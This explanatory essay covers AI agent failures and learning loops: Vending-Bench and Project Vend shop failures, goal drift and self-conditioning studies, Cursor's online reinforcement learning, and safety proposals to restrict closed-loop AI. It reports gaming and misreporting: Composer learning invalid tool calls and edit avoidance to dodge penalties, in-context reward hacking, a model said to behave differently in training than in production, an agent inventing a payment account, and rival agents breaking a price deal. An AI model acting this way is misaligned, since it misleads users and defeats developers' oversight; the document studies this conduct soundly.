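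A limited memory doesn't seem to explain the failures. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. When Backlund and Petersson varied the size of GPT-4o mini's memory, larger memories produced worse results.

The successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and it scores only the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about $5,000 in late 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so models that no longer collapse may still run the business poorly.

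In a version called the Arena, several agents compete, each with its own vending machine. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished an August 2026 test with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Competition changes prices and sales, so this score isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. It acted in bad faith, but this wasn't goal drift, because the instructions in Vending-Bench 2 are to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance.

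An agent's balance can't show whether it misunderstood its deliveries or just set poor prices. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending test, criticizes final outcomes in general for the same reason and also measures how well agents handle individual sites.

### A real shop

In the first phase of a project with Andon Labs, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month (*Project Vend*, 2025). Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over a messaging system, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to below $800.

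Claude found suppliers for unusual requests but priced badly. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Customers also talked it into discounts. When one pointed out that an employee discount made little sense because nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, Claude agreed and announced it would end the discount, but it was offering the discount again within days.

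In the second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic switched to newer Claude models and opened shops in other cities. It gave the agent better records of customers, stock and costs, and set procedures that made it look up prices and delivery times before it promised anything. It also added a second agent as manager. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare.

Anthropic thought the procedures helped a great deal and the manager much less, because the manager approved lenient requests far more often than it refused them. But the models, tools and instructions all changed between the phases, so comparing the phases can't show how much each change contributed.

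The improvement was also fragile. Futurism describes a kiosk that two agents ran in a newspaper's offices, one as shopkeeper and one as chief executive. The agents started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

### Missing, misread or ignored

The shops failed in several ways, but seldom because no information about the results existed.

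| Failure | Information that the agent had or could get | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Several models try to sell stock before it arrives | An expected date, then a report that the goods weren't there | Misread: a forecast taken for a delivery |
| Sonnet reports its daily fee to the FBI | The fee itself, every day | Misread |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku accuses a supplier of keeping its money, with deadlines that shrink from 30 days to one second | The stock record, which it had checked once, too early | Missing, because it didn't look again |
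| Gemini 1.5 Pro writes that it is down to its last few dollars | Its balance, about half the original $500 | Ignored |
| o3-mini describes its tool calls in prose for about 1,300 messages, so nothing happens | Prompts to use its tools, but no message that named the fault | Partly missing, partly ignored |
| Project Vend's agent sells metal cubes at a loss | The purchase cost | Missing, because it didn't check before it quoted |
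| Project Vend's agent brings back staff discounts | A customer's objection, which it had accepted | Ignored |

Haiku had the facts wrong but was still pursuing its goal. It was trying to recover the money for its business, and demanding a refund would have made sense if the supplier really had cheated it. The staff discounts are closer to the opposite case. The agent had correctly identified its customers and had acknowledged that the discount was a mistake, yet it repeatedly put pleasing those customers ahead of making a profit.

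One kind of failure can lead to the other. Sonnet lost track of its deliveries, concluded that the business had closed, and then refused to pursue its goal. The harness kept prompting it to continue the mission, without effect. Reminding an agent of its goal doesn't help if the agent has concluded that the goal is impossible. An accurate report that the goods had arrived might have helped.

### How a written goal loses its hold

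An agent doesn't need feedback to keep a goal that is written in its context. If its instructions are to reduce a portfolio's carbon emissions, those words stay the same whatever happens to the portfolio, and they affect every output as long as the harness keeps them in the context. A harness that keeps only recent text has to copy the instructions into each new context.

The influence of an agent's instructions can still weaken as its context grows. A language model's *attention* mechanism gives each token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the goal takes up 200 tokens, each with 50 times the weight of any other token. If the rest of the context is 10,000 tokens long, the goal receives half the total weight. If the rest grows to 100,000 tokens, the goal's share falls to 9%. Real models contain many attention calculations and can learn to focus sharply on instructions, so this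 dilution isn't inevitable. But the rest of the context also includes a long record of the agent's actions, and the model may continue the pattern of those actions even where it conflicts with the goal.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured how far agents strayed from an assigned goal in a simulated stock-trading job. They gave each agent a goal in its instructions, then exposed it to pressure towards competing goals. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. As the context got longer, the models became more likely to continue patterns in it, and this tendency correlated with drift.

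*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models and found them largely robust, even under deliberate pressure. But when these models started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many of them continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. The original goal was still in the context, so the record of earlier behaviour must have outweighed it. This matters for long jobs in which one agent hands its work to another.

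Drift needn't keep growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, model it as a random process with a pull back towards the goal. At each turn they measure the KL divergence between a model's predictions and those of a reference model that keeps to the goal. In a simplified version without the randomness, let *D* be this distance, and suppose that each turn adds 2 units and removes a tenth of whatever distance is already there:

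*D(t+1) = 0.9·D(t) + 2*

The distance then levels off at 20, where the two effects balance. Without the pull, it would reach 200 after 100 turns. If occasional reminders of the goal remove another unit per turn on average, the distance levels off at 10 instead.

Dongre and colleagues found this kind of levelling off in rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, and reminders reliably reduced the distance. These tasks were much shorter than running a shop for a year. The pull also comes from having the goal in the context and requires no observation of the world, so an agent can stay on its goal without learning whether its actions are working.

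### Errors that make further errors likelier

An agent can have a clear goal and next step and still carry out the step badly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this problem with a task that requires no planning. They gave a model a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received some of the words and had to add their numbers to a running total, without being told whether the total was right.

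Even models that were almost perfect at the first turn became more likely to make new errors as the task went on. This added to the build-up of small errors that occurs in any long task, as it does for a program that copies a driver. To find out why, the researchers wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at a later turn. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added properly to the previous total, so an inherited mistake didn't count again at every later turn.

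The model made more errors when the history contained more of them, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. A model trained to continue text tends to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models handled long histories better in general but still showed this effect.

Self-conditioning is a form of positive feedback, because a model's past errors make new ones more likely. Suppose a model errs on 1% of turns when its history is clean, and that this rate rises by half the fraction of past turns that contain errors. If the long-run error rate is *e*, then *e* = 0.01 + 0.5·*e*, so *e* is 2%. If the rate rises by nine-tenths of that fraction instead, *e* is 10%, even though the model still errs on only 1% of turns when its history is clean.

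The effect largely disappeared in models that reason before they answer. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models stayed accurate no matter how many errors the history contained. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this was because reinforcement learning had trained the models to get answers right and not just to continue the text, and because earlier reasoning was left out of the context. Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks in a single turn. GPT-5 managed more than 1,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, while models without reasoning struggled to combine even a few.

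Reasoning helps here because the context already contains everything needed for the correct total, but an agent can't find out by reasoning whether a delivery has arrived. The worst Vending-Bench run of o3-mini, a reasoning model, began with the same mistake about deliveries as the others.

### Does recovery belong to the model or the harness?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that error recovery is a property of the harness. They describe a language model as open loop because it receives only what the harness puts into its context and retains nothing else between steps. A better model might make fewer errors, but it doesn't improve how the system responds to them. They limit the claim to long tasks and models of similar ability.

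The test combined three models with three harnesses on 100 software repairs, with two runs for each combination. The minimal harness kept the whole record, including raw error messages. The improved harness shortened the record, brought back relevant earlier steps, explained errors more clearly and retried failed tools. The full harness also made the model check its work, checked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of repairs that succeeded.

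| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness but not the model moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with 2.5 to 5 points for changing the model but not the harness. On average, the variance due to the harness was 7.8 times the variance due to the model.

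That ratio depends heavily on what Zhang and colleagues chose to compare. They picked models with almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard but designed the harnesses to be different. Three similar harnesses and three very unequal models could have produced the opposite result. The differences between models could also be due to chance. With 200 attempts per combination, a score has a typical error of about 3.5 points if the attempts are independent, and the models differ by about that much. The gains from the full harness are larger and appear in all three models, so they are less likely to be due to chance.

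The experiment didn't count recoveries either. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring the chance that an agent gets back to useful work within a given number of steps after an error, but leave this for future studies. Their reading of the records suggests that the full harness helped by flagging failed edits and tests that had tested nothing, which the agent might otherwise have treated as progress. Although they call the minimal harness open loop, it already returned results to the model, so the experiment compares poor feedback with better feedback.

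The last step in the table also counts against the strict claim that recovery depends only on the harness. Moving from the improved harness to the full one, which added most of the recovery mechanisms, raised GLM-5.1's score by 9 points, GPT-5.4's by 5 and Kimi K2.6's by 1.5. If the strict claim were true, similar models should have gained similar amounts, though chance may explain some of the difference.

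In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and Claude 3.5 Haiku $373 under the same harness. The two models differ too much in ability for this gap to contradict Zhang and colleagues' limited claim, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's recovery is harder to reconcile with it. The harness had no special mechanism for recovery and mostly just kept prompting the model to continue. The model recovered when it compared the date of an email with the time of its own attempt. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that reasoning reduced the effect of past errors without help from a harness.

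Oota and colleagues raised DeepSeek's score on household tasks from 44% to 84% just by having it split each task into subgoals and work through them under a fixed structure. Changing the harness can therefore matter more than changing the model. The harness controls which results reach the model and when, but the model must also use those results to change its next action if the agent is to recover from an error. A clean test would insert the same errors into the records of models with very different abilities, run each model under several harnesses, and count how often each combination recovers.

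### Borrowing goal maintenance from cybernetics

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, propose an answer to goal drift that they call *agent cybernetics*. They borrow homeostasis, in which a system keeps its essential variables within safe limits despite disturbances, and apply it to an agent's goal.

The design has two loops. In the fast loop, the harness puts a summary of the goal back into the context at regular intervals. For a programming agent, it would do this every 20 to 50 steps, and the summary would contain the original request, the finished and unfinished items, and any requirements that the program currently breaks. If the list of broken requirements doesn't shrink over several summaries, the slower loop takes over and either reformulates the goal or asks a person for help.

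The proposed harness is also meant to prevent *feedback blindness*, in which a model reads that an action failed and then produces the same plan again. After a failed test, the harness would reject any edit until the model wrote a diagnosis naming the failing test and its likely cause.

Wang and colleagues argue for this design but report no experiments. Their intervals and thresholds are proposals, and nobody has shown that a reminder every 20 steps works better than one every 200. Other studies have tested some of the parts. Dongre and colleagues found that reminders reduce drift in conversations. Zhang and colleagues' full harness added self-checks, a detector for repeated actions and a measure of drift all at once, so the gain can't be credited to any one of them. Like the required diagnosis, Project Vend's procedures forced the agent to consult information before it acted.

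The slower loop has the least support. It is also risky, because an agent allowed to rewrite its goal after repeated failure could replace a hard goal with an easy one. Wang and colleagues recognise this and require the agent to justify any change against the original request, but this check may be weak if the same model writes and judges the justification. Referring the change to a person avoids that problem by adding a loop run by a human.

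The summary of progress is more promising than a bare reminder because it can include facts about the world, but its usefulness depends on whether the harness or the model writes it. A harness that lists broken requirements from real test results gives the agent new evidence at every check. A summary the model writes from memory can repeat its mistakes. Sonnet's, for example, would have recorded every 20 steps that the business was closed.

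## Language models whose weights stay fixed after release

Suppose a software company renames a command, and a coding agent whose training ended before the change uses the old name. The command fails, the harness returns an error message, and the agent finds the new name two minutes later. In the next session it makes the same mistake. Over a million such sessions, rediscovering the new name would take almost four years of running time. Notes saved by the harness can prevent the mistake from recurring for one customer, but not for others.

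The agent in this example has a within-task loop but no learning loop. Researchers disagree about whether the missing learning loop only wastes effort or also limits what a language model can understand. Both sides of the main dispute argue in terms of active inference, the theory behind Wilson and colleagues' measure of agency.

### One error and two ways to reduce it

According to active inference, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input. The difference between the predicted and actual input is the *prediction error*. *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways an agent can reduce this error. It can change its beliefs to fit the input, or it can act so that the input comes to fit its beliefs. For example, someone who expects a warm bath and feels cold water can accept that the bath is cold or turn on the hot tap.

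An agent that always changed its beliefs would never act, so some expectations have to resist revision. Di Paolo and colleagues treat the expectation of a body temperature of about 37 °C as more or less built in. People whose temperature falls shiver or ask for a blanket rather than learning to expect 35 °C. In this theory, a goal is a prediction that the agent holds on to while it changes the world. An agent may also act just to get information, for instance by switching on a light before crossing a room.

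Training a language model to predict text reduces prediction error only by changing the weights, because the text stays the same whatever the model predicts. After release, the model's outputs can change the world, but prediction errors no longer change the weights.

### Whether it matters who acted

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues argue that passive training leaves out the tests on which genuine understanding depends. An organism's model of the world has to predict and control what its own movements do to its senses, so every action tests the model. Their critics Kulveit and colleagues summarise them as also arguing that interaction gives organisms a "sense of mattering" on which their later knowledge rests.

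Three of the same researchers, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), restated the position a year later in *Shared worlds, shared minds*. They ask whether a book about carpentry could enable an AI system to make a chair. They also explain that outcomes matter to an organism because it senses the state of its own body, and this feedback teaches it which outcomes are good or bad for it. Language models lack this feedback because they have no body to keep alive.

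*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that the gap between language models and animals is one of degree. Language models already act on the world through their text. People post it on web pages, users carry out the plans in it, other software takes it as input, and readers pick up ideas from it. Some of these effects end up in the text on which developers train later models, but language models mostly don't perceive them. Animals perceive and act all the time, whereas in 2023 developers trained a new generation of a model only about once a year, and its training data mostly didn't reflect what the previous generation had done.

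Kulveit and colleagues use the same theory to explain why models state falsehoods so fluently. They compare training to overhearing conversations that jump every few minutes to another year, place and set of speakers. Someone who hears that a woman drew her sword and shouted "Heretics must die!" can't tell whether the story is about the Middle Ages, a fantasy novel or a video game. A person's guesses stay tied to one place and time because of incoming sensations, which a model trained on jumbled text lacks. The researchers suggest remedies that don't require giving the model a body. Developers could present training documents in a more orderly way, and could mark which words the model produced itself, as Ortega and colleagues proposed in their work on self-delusion.

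Training new models on reported outcomes answers the objection that language models can't act, but it does little to answer the objection that outcomes don't matter to them. If a user reports that a plan failed and the next model learns from the report, the failure has provided feedback, but nothing was at stake for the model. Faster retraining won't settle this second objection, which resembles the dispute over enactive definitions of agency.

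The two positions on understanding are closer than they first appear. Pezzulo and colleagues (2025) accept that a large and varied enough record might contain every relevant contingency, in which case it wouldn't matter who had acted. But they suspect that learning only from people limits a model to what people know and express. They also accept that interaction need not be physical. A digital sports coach, for example, could learn from athletes' results which advice works.

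The experiments with passive Atari networks support a limited version of this worry. Those networks failed when their training data didn't contain the actions they were likely to choose. The text used to train language models is much more varied, and people who were acting and correcting themselves produced a lot of it. Passive training should therefore cause the most trouble where a model makes mistakes that people rarely make, or where people seldom write down what happened next.

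### Three routes back to the weights

Kulveit and colleagues described three routes by which the results of a released model's outputs could reach the weights of its successors. From loosest to tightest, they are:

1. Text that the model wrote appears on the internet, and developers train the next model on it without filtering it out.
2. Developers collect users' conversations with the model and fine-tune later versions on them.
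3. Training continues while the model is in use, with its outputs and the users' responses as the training signal.

A feedback loop is tighter, in their sense, when results return sooner, successive models share more weights, and interactions make up more of the training data. A model that reads results in its context, searches the web, or learns by reinforcement before release has a minimal loop. But none of these activities brings what happens during use into later training.

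The first route is open to any developer who trains on recent web pages, many of which now contain model-written text. But these pages carry little information about what happened when people used that text. If a website publishes a model's cake recipe, the next model can learn that the recipe exists, but the page stays the same whether or not the cake rose, unless somebody adds a comment or takes the recipe down. Published text does carry some information about results, since people are probably more likely to publish code that runs than code that doesn't.

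Kulveit and colleagues also require successive models to be similar enough for a later one to identify with an earlier one. Commercial practice complicates this requirement. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the software company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2.5 on the open weights of Kimi 2.5, another company's model. Text by earlier Kimi models is therefore as much a part of Composer 2.5's past as text by earlier versions of Composer.

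Conversations carry more information about results than web pages do. A user who runs a model's code and reports an error message has recorded what the code did. Silence is harder to interpret, because a user who leaves may be satisfied or may have given up. Training on conversations is also slow if it follows the usual release schedule. Jain writes in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that most providers train on static data or use paid labellers, and release a new model only every few months.

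### A model that changes every few hours

Cursor's own products come closest to the third route. Its code editor includes a model called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 the model handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor used programmers' responses to its suggestions to train it.

Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

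0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best if it makes a suggestion when *p* is above 25% and shows nothing otherwise.

Training uses a *policy gradient*. For each suggestion, the algorithm calculates which small change to the weights would have made that suggestion more likely, then multiplies the change by the reward. Averaged over many suggestions, these changes make accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The calculation is correct only for suggestions that the current weights produced, so after each update Cursor has to release the new weights and collect new responses. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, enough time for 25 to 33 million requests.

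The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore probably hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Most of the benefit came from showing fewer suggestions that users would have rejected.

Tab seems to be an early case of online reinforcement learning for a language model in a production service. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) calls it the first success for online reinforcement learning in production, but that is too broad, since websites had long used programs like the one that chooses headlines.

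*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system for Composer, Cursor's agent that edits files and runs commands. Composer had mostly learned in simulated coding environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Each cycle of the new system gathers billions of tokens from real sessions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if it passes, as often as every five hours.

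When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on its users, edits from the improved version were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small, and Cursor reports no margins of error.

This loop is very tight by Kulveit and colleagues' three measures. Results return within hours, each version starts from the weights of the last, and this stage of training consists entirely of interactions with users. But learning isn't strictly continuous, because every session within a cycle runs on fixed weights. An agent that hits the renamed command still has to find the new name from the error message. If the reward reflects the wasted time, later versions could stop making the mistake within days instead of months.

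### What keeps most models fixed

Coding suits this kind of training unusually well. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets a response from the user within an hour of suggesting an edit, and the edited files show whether the user kept the change. The result of a chatbot's advice about a pension might take thirty years to appear. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because the user will judge a finished piece of work.

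Forgetting is another obstacle, which on-policy methods and self-distillation reduce but don't eliminate. Each update can also make earlier test results out of date, so a developer that updates a model every five hours has to test it as often. Some safety proposals would restrict learning after release for related reasons.

Research on continual learning sometimes uses "closed loop" in a different sense. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) presents a closed-loop method meant to make learning automatic and continuous. One part of the system compresses data, another reconstructs it, and the system corrects itself through a contest between the two. The whole loop is inside the learner, so it can run without information about what an action did to the world.

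Training a model on feedback from the world also causes problems. Cursor's system taught Composer two habits that the company didn't want. One was writing invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained invalid calls, so Composer avoided the penalty for failing. Jackson and colleagues describe this as deliberate, but a simpler mechanism could produce it. Penalties make ordinary attempts at hard tasks less likely and everything else more likely, including invalid calls, which carried no penalty.

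Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of responses that contained edits fell steeply. Cursor's staff noticed and changed the reward, as they had earlier when they began counting broken calls as failures.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulated test, since people who are trying to get work done will notice. That may be true, but in both examples staff had to repair the reward to bring it back in line with what Cursor wanted. More cycles with the original rewards would have strengthened the habits, because the learning loop was working towards its goal as those rewards measured it.

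### Would a closed loop make models more self-aware?

Kulveit and colleagues predict that tighter feedback loops will increase a model's functional self-awareness, such as its ability to work out its own situation and recognise its own effects. They imagine a person whose only sensory input comes from dozens of security cameras. Knowing their hair colour would help this person find themselves in the pictures, but waving a hand would be a highly effective way to do so.

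Pezzulo and colleagues note that even primitive organisms use internal signals about their own movements to tell the effects they cause from outside events. When a language model generates text, its output becomes part of its input. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people can't distinguish their own actions from outside influences. Markers in chat software can supply part of this distinction by labelling the model's words, but they don't label the effects of those words.

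There is little direct evidence for the prediction. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says the model can sometimes distinguish a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in training than in production. This is an anecdote, and a model could detect a fake environment from surface clues, such as missing files, without any information about the effects of its own actions. The behaviour also appeared during simulated training, so it doesn't show what learning from real users adds.

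A better test would train two models with different habits, A and B, on the same conversations between A and its users, so that only A learns from the results of its own behaviour. Researchers would then ask each model to pick out its own new answers from a mixture and to predict how users will respond to them. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction implies that A should do better than B at these tasks, and that B should do better if both train on B's conversations instead.

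This differs from the tandem experiment in that two models with identical weights that receive identical updates stay identical, whichever of them held the conversations. If closing the loop increases self-awareness, it must be because the training data now describe the learner, not because the model acted.

### Would it make them change the world to fit their predictions?

Kulveit and colleagues also predict that a closed loop would lead models to change the world to match their predictions more closely. They think that reducing prediction error could alone cause this, even if developers did not try to build agents.

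A weaker version of this happens whenever people copy what a model writes. Suppose a model uses a phrase in 30% of its explanations of a subject, while people use it in 10% of theirs. In each generation, retraining moves the model's usage half of the way towards people's, and readers who pick up the phrase move people's usage a tenth of the way towards the model's. The two figures meet at 13.3%. If retraining closed only a tenth of the gap and readers closed half of it, they would meet at 26.7%. In both cases people's usage moves towards the model's, but this effect isn't unique to models, since a popular dictionary influences spelling in the same way.

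For a model to have a drive of this kind, training would have to favour some outputs because they make later text easier to predict. Ordinary training doesn't do this directly, because it adjusts the weights to predict a given set of texts and doesn't account for how the model's outputs affect future texts. Selection over several generations of models could have some indirect effect. If a model writes a clear explanation and thousands of people repeat it, the next model's training data will contain many copies, and the model will learn it well. However, this process favours whatever people like to repeat, which may not be what is easiest to predict.

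Body temperature suggests another reason for doubt. People respond to cold by acting because they can't unlearn the expectation of 37 °C. During training, all of a language model's expectations can change to fit the data, so learning is the easy way to remove an error. After release, its expectations are fixed, but nothing penalises its errors. A model would resemble a person shivering in the cold only if it kept some predictions fixed and continued to reduce the errors they caused.

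Cursor's Tab is a borderline case. It predicts the programmer's next edit, and the programmer makes the prediction come true by pressing the Tab key. Under the simplified reward, increasing the chance of acceptance from 30% to 50% raises the average reward from 0.05 to 0.25. The increase is the same whether the suggestions have improved or programmers have stopped reading them carefully.

But Cursor designed the reward that puts pressure on Tab, so even clear evidence of manipulation wouldn't confirm a prediction about the effects of prediction error alone. Composer's broken tool calls don't confirm it either, for the same reason, but they do show that a learning loop can produce unintended behaviour that changes which data reach the learner.

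Researchers could look for the predicted drive by training a model only to predict its conversations with simulated users. For each question, the model would start with two equally useful answers, one that leads users to reply in stock phrases and one that leads to varied replies. If repeated training made the first answer more common, but not in a control model whose users gave replies unrelated to its answers, the prediction would have real support. The ordinary training calculation gives little reason to expect that result.

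### Learning from experience instead of from people

David Silver, who led work on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, make a case for interactive learning that doesn't depend on active inference. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience. They expect this experience to "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems" (quoted in Turing Post).

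A central argument of *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, excerpted in *Reading Notes of Welcome to the Era of Experience*, is that rewards should come from an agent's experience of its environment instead of from "human prejudgement". A labeller who reads a program and likes the look of it is judging it before seeing results, such as whether it still works a month later. Cursor's measure of whether an edit stays in the code falls between human prejudgement and observed results, since users may keep faulty code that they haven't yet tested.

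Pezzulo and colleagues cite Silver and Sutton's idea that interaction could take AI systems past the limits of human data, but they are more cautious about how soon this could happen outside games and other tasks with clear scores. Learning in the physical world takes time and energy and wears out machines, and current methods handle noise and ambiguity poorly. People also have fewer chances to oversee systems that learn on their own, so Pezzulo and colleagues suggest training AI systems partly through cooperation with people, though they acknowledge that researchers have hardly explored this option. Investors seem less cautious, since according to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a first funding round reported at about one billion dollars.

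In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models have no real goals. In his view, predicting the next word isn't a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence what comes next. Without a goal, a system has no standard for judging its actions right or wrong, so it has nothing to learn from in ordinary use.

Patel replied in October on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He described imitation as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each episode lasts a single token. This comparison weakens his case more than it helps, because in an episode of one token, no action can affect a later one. Sutton objects that this influence is missing, and Butlin denied that AlexNet was an agent for the same reason.

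Patel's stronger argument is that imitation can prepare a model to learn from real results, even if it isn't enough by itself. The distillation studies support this, since their student models learned from a teacher's answers before learning from their own.

Many current models also learn by more than imitation before anyone uses them. Composer 2.5 learned by reinforcement in a simulated version of Cursor's harness, with rewards for success, brevity and elegance. During this training, its outputs affected what happened next and how much reward it received, so Sutton's objection to next-word prediction doesn't apply to that stage.

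Sutton could reply that the developer chose those rewards, so the goals aren't the model's own. But the computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and he allowed for an intelligent servant whose goals come from someone else. His definition appears in the discussion of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*.

One commenter in that discussion answers Sutton from active inference, arguing that systems that only reduce prediction error, without any reward, are still intelligent and learn powerful abstractions because they have to compress their data. This helps to explain how a model can know so much without ever having pursued a goal, but not why it would use that knowledge for one purpose rather than another. Active inference attributes people's purposes to expectations that resist revision, while a language model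 gets its purposes from later training and from the instructions in its context.

The context also provides some of the learning that Sutton thinks is missing, and reinforcement learning before release can make a model better at using the results in its context. Neither helps much with the renamed command, because training ended before the name changed and the error message is lost when the session ends. Patel expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first and then build successors that learn the way Sutton describes.

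## Safety designs that leave the loop open on purpose

Silver and Sutton hope for agents that learn directly from the results of their actions. Some people who worry about AI safety would rather prevent that. Worley (2024) gives the basic reason in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. A system that can't use the results of its actions can't make itself better at reaching its goal. A person has to improve it, and can first consider whether the improvement is a good idea.

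Worley's example is a machine that makes paperclips. If an open-loop machine makes too few, it keeps doing so until an engineer adjusts it, and the engineer might instead decide that the world has enough paperclips. A closed-loop machine can measure the shortfall and adjust itself without anyone's agreement.

### A proposal to restrict closed-loop AI

Worley would restrict AI systems that can modify their own behaviour without a training process that includes a person. This would probably mean a moratorium on autonomous systems with no person in the loop, especially those that improve themselves or train other AI systems. He guesses that this would make people perhaps 20% safer, but he gives no calculation for this figure.

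The proposal's ban on systems that improve themselves cuts the learning loop, and its ban on autonomous systems cuts the within-task loop. A coding agent with fixed weights satisfies the first ban but may violate the second, because it acts on error messages without asking anyone. Cursor's Composer is harder to classify, because the answer depends on how much of the testing between its updates is done by people.

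Worley lists several weaknesses himself. No physical system is completely open loop. Anyone can join two open-loop systems into a closed one, for instance by connecting a program that writes advertisements to another that reads the sales figures and requests the next advertisement. A language model can be closed loop in its context even if its weights are open loop. A closed-loop system might be mistaken for an open-loop one until it is too late to control it. Developers also keep improving open-loop systems, so these systems may become dangerous anyway.

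One commenter on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* called the idea a non-starter because its safety comes from crippling what the system can do. Worley replied that most policy proposals for AI safety work this way, and that a government might deliberately accept weaker systems for a modest gain in safety.

Another commenter, Jordan Reynolds, pointed out that closed-loop AI is already common in industry. Since the mid-1990s, factories have used *model predictive control*, often with neural networks. The controller predicts how a process will respond to several possible sequences of adjustments. It makes the first adjustment in the best sequence, measures the result and plans again. Self-driving cars, drones and advanced heating systems use related methods. Restricting all of these would be very expensive and would do little about the systems that worry Worley.

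Engineers already cap how far and how fast these controllers can change a setting. This suggests a different rule that would allow feedback, but only within fixed limits. It works in a factory because the engineers know which valves and heaters the controller can adjust and what range is safe for each. Nobody can write a list of adjustable settings and safe ranges for an agent that can run any command on a computer.

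In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes restricting AI by capability rather than by feedback. He would "close the gates" to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) and superintelligence, and have people build other things instead.

### When feedback makes behaviour worse

Worley makes a general argument but cites no incidents. Evidence that feedback can do harm comes from *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Composer's invalid tool calls were a mild example in a learning loop. In 2024, Pan and colleagues described a version that needs only a within-task loop, which they called *in-context reward hacking*.

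*LCO* (2026), which presents a method for constraining agents, formally defines in-context reward hacking. Suppose people score the agent's whole record for helpfulness and safety after each round. In-context reward hacking has occurred if the helpfulness score has risen since the first round and the safety score has fallen. This can happen when the agent refines its output or changes its strategy, without any change to its weights.

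The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes social media posts more and more toxic to increase engagement. Suppose a harness returns the number of replies to each post, and the model writes the next post in the style of the one with the most replies. If rude posts attract more replies, the posts become ruder, although nobody asked for rudeness. A model that never received the counts might still write a rude post, but it would have no information pushing it to become ruder.

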